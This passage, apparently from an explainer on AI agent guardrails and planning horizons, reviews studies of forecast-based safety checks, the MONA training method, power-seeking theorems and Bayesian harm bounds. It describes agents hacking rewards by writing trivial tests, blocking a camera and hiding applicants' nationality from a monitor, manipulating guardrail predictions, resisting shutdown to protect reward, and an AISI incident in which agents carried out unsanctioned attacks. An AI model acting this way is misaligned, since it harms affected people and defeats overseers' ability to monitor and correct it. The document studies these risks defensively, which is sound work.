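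Optional forecasts did little to make agents safer. Qwen's safety score fell by 3.4 points when it could consult its own forecasts, by 5.9 with forecasts from Gemini, and by 4.8 with forecasts from DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Agents consulted the predictor in 25% to 47% of office runs. They usually changed their next action afterwards, but the recorded rate of correcting unsafe actions ranged from zero to 20%, depending on the model.

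Results were worse on the household tasks, which come from the IS-Bench benchmark. The most informative measure here is how often the agent completed a task and passed every safety check. Binding forecasts raised this rate from 20% to 33% for Gemini, but lowered it from 28% to 21% for GLM and slightly for Qwen and GPT-5.6-Terra. The agents completed most tasks with or without forecasts, so their main problem was doing them safely.

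Binding forecasts also required many more tokens, the units of text that a model processes. Average use rose from about 135,000 to 850,000 tokens per office task (6.3-fold) and from 45,000 to 141,000 per household task (3.2-fold). Much of the increase came from repeating the history and rules for each check and from revising blocked actions.

Using a different model as the predictor didn't solve these problems. Binding forecasts raised Qwen's safety score by 2.7 points when Gemini checked its actions and by 3.7 points when DeepSeek did, both less than when Qwen checked its own actions. A second model can catch errors that the first one misses, but only if it understands the situation at least as well.

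### How far ahead the forecasts hold

Zhao and colleagues then tested the forecasts themselves on recorded runs. They showed each of seven models the start of a run and the next proposed action, and asked whether a particular step would break a rule. Counting the proposed action as the first step, they asked about steps up to the sixth in office tasks and the third in household tasks.

Overall accuracy often stayed high at later steps, but it is a poor guide to safety. If 10% of actions are risky, a predictor that never warns is right 90% of the time and misses every risky action. The more useful measure is *recall*, the share of risky actions that the predictor detects. For several models, recall dropped sharply after the first step. Qwen3.5-27B's recall in office tasks was lower at every later step than at the first, whether it simulated the steps in between or judged the distant step directly.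 But when Qwen-AgentWorld, a model trained to simulate the environments that agents work in, judged distant steps directly, its recall stayed fairly steady. Some of the household results also recovered at later steps.

Simulating the intermediate steps did not reliably improve predictions. At the sixth step, when Qwen3.5-27B had the full rules, simulation made it more accurate overall but worse at finding risky actions. This fits Chen and colleagues' decision to avoid simulation, though the best method varied between models and measures. Giving a predictor task-specific rules sometimes improved its recall, so part of the difficulty is knowing what counts as a violation.

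The test is also harder than the prediction a guardrail sometimes needs to make. To predict whether the fifth step will break a rule, the predictor has to guess what the agent will choose to do before then. In an irrecoverable state, harm follows whatever the agent does, so the predictor doesn't have to guess its later choices. After the tidying agent deletes *test-2* with no backup, the predictor needs to know only that the release program will run on Friday. Poor recall at later steps therefore doesn't prove that language models would miss a harm of this kind. But predicting a leak that depends on the agent's next few choices, like the one in Dhodapkar and Pishori's example, does require guessing those choices.

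### False forecasts and exact ones

If binding forecasts work because of what they predict, making them wrong should remove the benefit. Zhao and colleagues tested this with Qwen on the office tasks. They first reversed the forecasts, so the guardrail blocked actions the model had predicted to be harmless and allowed those it had predicted to be harmful. Qwen's safety score rose to 90.1, higher than with the real forecasts, while completion fell to 13.7. Gemini scored a perfect 100 on safety and 4.7 on completion. Most actions are harmless, so the reversed guardrail blocks most of what the agent tries to do, which leaves it few chances to break rules.

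We therefore can't tell from the safety score alone whether a guardrail predicts anything. Similarly, ProbGuard's strictest setting made runs safe mainly by ending them.

In another test, Zhao and colleagues replaced the explanation in each forecast with unrelated text but kept the original verdict on whether the action was risky. Qwen's safety score rose from 85.1 to 88.6, and its completion score fell from 82.4 to 71.9. This suggests that the verdict was enough to stop unsafe actions, and that the explanation helped the agent find a safe way to finish. Zhao and colleagues conclude more broadly that safety gains don't depend on the content of the forecast, but the verdict they kept is the most important part of that content. For Gemini, the unrelated text lowered both scores.

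They also tested forecasts with no prediction error. Before each action, a program ran it in a separate copy of the environment and checked the result against the available safety rules. With this exact feedback, Gemini's safety score rose from 72.2 to 82.4 and its completion score from 88.2 to 89.7. Qwen scored 84.7 on safety and GLM scored 73.8, no better than with ordinary forecasts.

Errors in predicting the next step were therefore a large part of Gemini's problem, but not of the other two models'. All three still committed violations when given exact feedback, which covers only one step and only the rules that the program can check. If the tidying agent tried Monday's deletion of *test-2* in a copy, the result would look harmless unless the copy also ran forward to Friday's release.

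Exact forecasts don't help an agent that uses them badly. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) let nine models try out actions in an exact copy of their environment before acting. The four tasks included pushing boxes, moving a robot arm and crossing a frozen lake without falling in. Six of the nine models had a lower average success rate with the copy than without it, and one was unchanged. GPT-5 improved by one percentage point and GPT-5-mini by two.

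Agents used the copy on anywhere from 7% of tasks to almost all of them, depending on the model. Those that used it more often succeeded less, though this may be because they used it when a task was hard. Requiring agents to run a simulation before acting made average results worse. Agents often repeated simulations without making progress, misread the results, or lost track of the task. Qian and colleagues suggest that an agent should compare several possible actions, because one that tests only its first idea tends to look for confirmation.

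These models are older than those in Zhao and colleagues' study, and the tests measured success rather than safety. GPT-5 had the best individual result, raising its success rate on the frozen lake from 77% to 89%. A single wrong step on the lake ends the attempt, and the copy shows the fall before it happens. This kind of forecast is the easiest to use because the harm is immediate and the agent only has to choose another direction.

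### Foreseeing harm and going ahead

Zhao and colleagues' records show how agents fail to use a forecast. In one office task, an agent had to file a compliance report. It sensibly consulted the predictor because the filing was irreversible. The predictor found no violation, and the agent filed the report. The benchmark then recorded a breach of a rule about access to a related case. The forecast had missed the breach and made the agent more confident in its plan.

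In a household task, an agent had to pour water from a kettle into a mug beside a live power strip. The guardrail blocked the action and advised switching off the strip first. The agent tried, but the simulated strip had no working switch, so the agent again proposed pouring the water. This time the predictor estimated the risk at 0.45, below the threshold of 0.7, so the guardrail allowed the action even though the strip was still live. The agent failed the safety check.

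An agent that can keep proposing the same action gives the guardrail more chances to make a mistake. If a predictor wrongly approves a dangerous action 20% of the time, and its errors are independent, it has a 49% chance of approving at least one of three attempts. A company could prevent this by keeping the action blocked until something relevant changes in the environment. In the kettle example, a failed attempt to switch off the strip would not count as such a change.

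Some agents foresaw a danger without a predictor. One agent booking a group reservation considered checking with the provider first, which it called "an extra round trip but safer". It then decided that it had enough information and submitted the booking while its question was still unanswered. Another turned off an electric fan before cleaning it. A company can't rely on an agent to take such precautions just because it is capable of taking them.

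The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) recorded a much more serious failure. On 28 July 2026, its security team noticed unusual data transfers during a test of agents' hacking abilities. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organizations. AISI had given them access to the open internet and switched off some safety filters. One model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, had pursued a supply-chain attack, which targets software that other people rely on.

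In October, AISI examined the causes of the attack in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. As the title indicates, the institute treats the attack as an alignment failure, meaning that the model pursued something its operators did not want. A more accurate forecast of harm won't stop an agent that is willing to cause it.

An independent guardrail doesn't depend on the agent heeding its predictions, but those predictions can be wrong or manipulated. In *False Prophets*, Imgrund, Wimbauer and colleagues (2026) describe a clean-up script that deletes files from a folder whose location is stored in a variable. The guardrail's world model assumes that the variable exists, as it would on many build servers, and predicts a harmless clean-up. On the real machine the variable is missing, and the script deletes system files. Imgrund and colleagues also show that attackers can cause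 such errors deliberately, so that the guardrail classifies a harmful command as safe. Some weaknesses are hard to remove, because no predictor has every detail of the machine or can always determine how long a program will run.

A calculation for *live* shows that forecasts help much more when a guardrail acts on them than when the agent does. Suppose again that the tidying agent has a 1% chance each day of trying to delete the volume by mistake, and that a predictor recognizes 95% of these mistakes. Suppose also that the predictor only warns the agent, which corrects itself after one warning in five, the best rate in the office tests. The volume's chance of surviving 200 working days is then 20%, compared with 13% without a predictor. If the guardrail instead blocks every deletion the predictor recognizes as a mistake, and the agent doesn't try again that day, the chance is 90%.

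A 99% chance of survival would require the guardrail to catch 99.5% of the mistakes. To be 95% confident of that rate, the company would need to test the guardrail on about 600 mistaken deletions without a miss. The test cases would also have to resemble the mistakes the agent makes in practice, including any that an attacker has planned. Dhodapkar and Pishori's test set contained 38 violations, and their monitor missed two.

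## Can longer foresight make an agent more dangerous?

The calculations for *live* assume that the agent tries to delete the volume by mistake. An agent that plans further ahead may also find reasons to do damage on purpose. That depends on whether it uses the extra foresight to reject actions (the screening horizon) or to pursue its goal (the optimisation horizon).

### One forecast, two uses

Suppose the tidying agent gets a reward of 1 for each gigabyte it frees and a penalty of 1 for each deletion. *test-2* holds only a few kilobytes of settings, so deleting it on Monday gives the agent a net reward of about −1. Production also runs a program that protects a 500-gigabyte archive. If the agent deletes *test-2*, production fails on Friday and the archive loses its protection. The agent can then delete the archive that day for a net reward of 499.

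A check with a screening horizon of four days predicts Friday's failure and rejects the deletion. An agent whose optimisation horizon includes Friday makes the same prediction and deletes *test-2*, because −1 on Monday and 499 on Friday add up to 498. If its optimisation horizon ends on Thursday, it does not delete the volume.

Discounting is a weak substitute for a fixed cut-off. With a discount factor of γ, the plan is worthwhile whenever 499γ⁴ > 1, or for any γ above about 0.21. At that threshold, the usual formula, 1/(1 − γ), gives an effective horizon of only about 1.3 steps.

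A longer optimisation horizon can also make an agent safer. If the company subtracted 1,000 from the agent's reward for a production failure, an agent that looked ahead to Friday would leave *test-2* alone, while one that looked only to Thursday would ignore the penalty. The penalties of Thomas and colleagues work this way, which is why a short-sighted agent needs a much larger penalty. The danger of a longer horizon comes from harms that the designer left out of the reward.

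An agent can also use a forecast made to screen its actions when it plans. If a guardrail gives the agent its reason for blocking the deletion, the agent can learn from that explanation how to remove the archive's protection. Zhao and colleagues recorded a milder case, in which an agent took a forecast of zero risk as confirmation of the action it had already planned.

### Why many goals favour keeping options open

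The archive example depends on one particular reward. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) asked what the best possible agent would do under most rewards.

Suppose an agent can either let the company switch it off or stay on. If it stays on, it passes through one intermediate state and then chooses one of three final states to remain in. Being off is a fourth final state. Every state has a random reward between 0 and 1. An agent that maximizes only its long-run average reward chooses the best of the four final states, and being off is the best only a quarter of the time.

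The proof works without random rewards. If a set of rewards makes being off the best outcome, swapping the reward for being off with the reward for one of the other final states makes staying on best. Every arrangement that favours shutdown therefore has a counterpart that favours staying on, and when there is more than one other final state, most arrangements favour staying on.

The discount factor matters because the agent has to wait for its final state. If an agent that stays on can choose among k final states, the probability that staying on is optimal in this example is

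(1 − γ)/2 + γk/(k + 1).

| Final states available | γ = 0 | γ = 0.9 | γ close to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 72.5% | 75% |
| 99 | 50% | 94.1% | 99% |

An agent with γ = 0 compares only the next two states, so it gains nothing from having more options later.

A short horizon doesn't always remove the tendency. Turner and colleagues also prove that if one action offers a copy of everything another offers, plus more, most arrangements of the rewards favour the first action at every discount factor between 0 and 1. Few environments have such exact symmetry. Their results for average reward apply much more widely, but Turner and colleagues only conjecture that agents with a discount factor close to 1 tend to accumulate resources at others' expense. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) adds that short-sighted agents might tend to gather short-term power and far-sighted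 ones long-term power.

These theorems count possible rewards, but designers don't choose rewards at random. The theorems also assume a perfect agent that sees the whole state. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) relaxes the assumption of perfection and covers any decision-maker that a change of parameter can redirect from one outcome to another. By the same reasoning, most goals give an agent a reason not to break a vase, so keeping options open can be harmless. It becomes dangerous when one of the options is to avoid being switched off.

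### Agents that protect their reward

*Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that agents pose a special risk if they plan over long horizons much better than people do. If people tell such an agent to maximize its reward but might at some point withhold that reward, the agent has a strong incentive to remove human oversight.

An agent has more reason to protect its future rewards when its horizon is longer. Suppose an agent earns 1 a day, and each night there is a 1% chance that the company stops the payments for good. The agent can give up one day's reward to make this impossible. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, giving up the day raises its expected discounted total from about 50 to 99. With γ = 0.9, it lowers the total from about 9.2 to 9, so the agent keeps working and accepts the risk.

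Cohen and colleagues extend the argument to long-term planning agents in general, whether or not their developers used reinforcement learning. They expect tests of a sufficiently capable agent to be either uninformative or dangerous. An agent that recognises a test has a reason to behave well until the test ends, and a test that gives the agent a real chance to escape control is dangerous. They therefore propose that governments ban developers from building such agents and control the resources needed to build them.

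*Governance frameworks should address the prospect of AI systems* (2024), a summary released with the article, gives the view that no system existing at the time was capable enough to be an existential danger. That judgement is now more than two years old. The argument also assumes an agent that pursues its reward as a goal, which reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee.

### Moving the foresight to an overseer

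A developer can also keep the agent's optimisation horizon short and let somebody else look ahead. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a training method that does this, called "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". It is meant to prevent *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent combines several actions to earn a high reward in a way its designer would not want.

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to maximize its immediate reward plus the discounted rewards it expects later. MONA trains it to maximize

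r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a),

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The overseer can be a person, another model or a set of coded rules, but must not base the approval on what the action actually led to. The agent can still learn long plans, provided that each step looks useful to the overseer.

In the archive example, the agent loses 1 by deleting *test-2*, and an overseer who sees no point in deleting an almost empty volume gives no approval. So the agent has no reason to delete it, even if the overseer has never heard of the release program. Farquhar and colleagues consider the method's main advantage to be that the overseer can prevent a hack without recognising it.

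But suppose the overseer thinks removing small volumes is good tidying and gives it an approval of 2. The agent then learns to delete *test-2*, and production fails on Friday. MONA takes away the agent's reason to sabotage production, but it doesn't prevent an accident the overseer fails to foresee.

Farquhar and colleagues use a causal diagram to make the claim about incentives precise. An agent has an incentive to control something if its action can affect that thing and, through it, what the agent is trained to maximize. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives the agent an incentive to control every later state and reward, while MONA limits this to the immediate state, the immediate reward and the overseer's approval. A MONA agent still gains by making an action look better to the overseer than it is.

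### What the experiments found

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three environments. In the first, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The model was rewarded for writing correct tests, regardless of how much they covered. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write very simple tests and poor code that passed them. With MONA, it earned less measured reward but wrote code that did better on separate, thorough tests. The setting is somewhat artificial because the researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer so that training had something to improve.

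In the second environment, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct answer, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning scored higher than it could have without knowing the nationality, because it had learned to hide the nationality in its wording. For example, it described the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers changed only the nationality, that model's performance fell sharply, while the model trained with MONA was unaffected.

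Both methods used the same rewards in these two environments and differed only in whether the reward for the second step also influenced training on the first. The comparison therefore isolates the effect of the optimisation horizon well, although each task had only two steps.

The third environment, Camera Dropbox, allows longer plans. An agent on a small grid earns a reward of 1 for pushing a box into a hole, and a camera ends the game when it sees a box go in. The agent can earn twice as much by first pushing a box in front of the camera to block its view. With accurate approval, an agent with a horizon of one pushed in a single box as intended, while agents with long horizons blocked the camera. With noisy approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all. Even with a lot of noise, some intermediate horizon worked well without leading the agent to block the camera.

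Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, checked the published comparison between ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA using the original team's released data. Agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning hacked the reward in 91.5% of cases and behaved as intended in 7.7%. With MONA, the figures were 0% and 99.9%. This check confirms the original analysis but does not independently replicate the experiment.

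Heath also replaced the perfect approval with classifiers trained on examples of good and bad behaviour, as a real overseer might have to. The best agent trained this way never hacked the reward, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. It trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and Heath ran most settings only once. An agent that usually fails at the task has few chances to cheat at it, so the result doesn't show whether imperfect approval is safe.

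### What short-sighted training leaves open

Approval can reintroduce a long horizon when it is based on a prediction of the outcome. In one version of the loan test, Farquhar and colleagues based the approval on a simulation in which a fixed copy of the model made the decision. The agent learned to pass the applicant's nationality to that copy through the tone of its summary. Using a prediction market would carry a similar risk, because traders might notice the hidden information and correctly forecast a high reward.

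A simulator's accuracy therefore helps when it is used for screening but becomes a drawback when its results are used as approval. A simulator that runs forward to Friday would catch the deletion of *test-2*. But if a developer trains the tidying agent on the simulated reward, the simulator also credits the deletion with the archive's 499. Training an agent against a guardrail's verdicts is also dangerous. Farquhar and colleagues warn that ordinary reinforcement learning can teach an agent to evade a monitor, for example by compressing malicious code so that a scanner misses it.

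MONA can also reduce performance when the overseer can't judge a step. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts at first thought was a mistake. An overseer would probably not have approved it, so an agent trained with MONA would have struggled to learn it. In theory, MONA finds the best possible policy if the approval equals the true future value of each action. If the approval reflects what an expert could achieve from each state, the agent does at least as well as the expert. So the agent's long-range planning is only as good as the overseer's. Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, since monitoring could still catch most reward hacking.

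Short-sighted training does not guarantee a short-sighted agent. Developers train language models to predict one token at a time, yet the models write coherent paragraphs. A model trained with MONA might also pursue long-term aims it acquired earlier in training, because MONA only avoids rewarding it for doing so.

A short horizon does not prevent harm that takes a single step. The agent at PocketOS deleted a production database with one request. Richens and colleagues also prove that when an agent has only immediate goals, its choices reveal little about what it expects to happen. Farquhar and colleagues recommend making each step too small for the agent to do unacceptable damage. If an agent can delete *live* with one request, no useful step is that small, because a request is the smallest action it can take. The company has to remove the agent's permission to delete *live* or put a delay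 on deletion.

### Prediction without a goal

Another approach is to build the predictor as a separate system with no goals. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a safety argument for such a design, called Scientist AI. Its Predictor estimates the probability that a statement is true. Separate program code does any planning, and the Predictor checks proposed actions for harm.

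The check compares the odds of harm if the system acts with the odds if it abstains. Suppose the designer allows an action to multiply the odds by at most five. If abstaining carries a 1% risk and acting a 5% risk, acting raises the odds from 0.0101 to 0.0526, a factor of 5.2, so the system doesn't act.

Training must never reward the Predictor for the effects of its answers. A guardrail trained on how its live forecasts turned out could improve its record by calling every difficult action dangerous, since nobody finds out whether a blocked action would have done harm. The Predictor therefore learns only from a fixed dataset. The dataset also separates facts from claims, so an engineer's message that *test-2* is unused counts as evidence of what the engineer wrote. Bengio and colleagues likewise intend the Predictor to explain the goals people express without adopting them. So far they have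 specified what the program that labels the data must achieve, but not how it works.

They argue that training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor. To help cause a disaster, a Predictor would have to underestimate the harm in a coordinated way across many questions. Few possible Predictors do this, and nothing in the training favours them. If a plan required 20 wrong answers, each with an independent probability of 10%, the chance of getting all 20 would be 10⁻²⁰.

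Errors with a common cause are far more likely. A Predictor with no data on the release program may get every question about *test-2* wrong. The 2026 argument does not cover deliberate misuse or unintentional mistakes caused by a lack of data or computing power. LawZero, the research organisation behind the design, adds that the argument does not by itself cover larger agents built on the Predictor.

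### A bound on the probability of harm

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, address uncertainty about how the world works. They imagine a committee whose members hold different theories, one of which is true. Averaging the members' forecasts can hide a danger that only a minority predicts, so it is safer to listen to the most worried member whose theory is still plausible.

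Let P(τ | D) be the probability of theory τ given the data D. The guardrail picks the theory that maximizes

P(τ | D) × (probability of harm under τ),

and uses that theory's probability of harm as its estimate. With enough independent observations, the true probability of harm is no higher than this estimate.

Suppose the guardrail considers three theories about *test-2*:

| Theory | Probability of the theory | Harm if the agent deletes *test-2* | Product |
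|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing reads it | 90% | 0.1% | 0.0009 |
| The release program reads it | 9% | 95% | 0.0855 |
| Production reads it directly | 1% | 100% | 0.01 |

The average probability of harm is about 10%, so a guardrail with a limit of 20% would allow the deletion. The cautious method picks the second theory, estimates the probability of harm at 95% and blocks the deletion.

The proof requires the true theory to be on the list with a probability above zero. If nobody has thought of the release program or production as possible readers, only the first theory is on the list, and the guardrail estimates the risk at 0.1%. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a critical note on the bound, objects that checking this condition amounts to checking that the world model is adequate, which is much of what a safety guarantee was supposed to establish. The note also praises the 2024 paper for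 stating the condition openly.

The objection is strongest for agents with a wide reach. If twelve programs could read *test-2*, there are 2¹² = 4,096 possible sets of readers, and a guardrail can consider them all. The true set is among them as long as the list of programs is complete, which an engineer can check. But nobody can list every way a colleague might react to an email. Cutting the agent's permissions therefore makes the bound's central assumption easier to satisfy.

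*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) argues that a guardrail has to be about as intelligent as the agent it oversees. If a trustworthy system that capable exists, it is unclear why anyone would use the untrusted agent. One answer is to build the agent from the Predictor itself, as Yoshua Bengio suggested in an interview with 80,000 Hours. But that agent would again combine foresight with a goal, and would need its own safety argument.

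### When a longer horizon adds risk

A longer screening horizon takes more computing time and causes more false alarms, but it gives the agent no new reason to do harm if only the guardrail uses the forecasts. A longer optimisation horizon adds risk when the reward leaves out some harm and the agent's permissions let it benefit from that harm later.

Longer foresight can also give an agent reason to use more of its reach. Searching fifty files for a token earns the tidying agent nothing that day, so if it is trained only on immediate reward, it has no incentive to search unless an overseer's approval rewards the search. An agent that counts next week's deletions has an incentive even without that approval.

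A guardrail is also much more likely to fail against deliberate attempts than against occasional mistakes. When the agent made mistakes on 1% of days, a guardrail that blocks 95% of attempts gave *live* a 90% chance of surviving 200 working days. If a longer optimisation horizon gives the agent a reason to try every day, and the guardrail's errors are independent, that chance falls to 0.95²⁰⁰, or less than 0.01%. In that case the company should remove the permission, and any other route to *live*, before lengthening the agent's planning.
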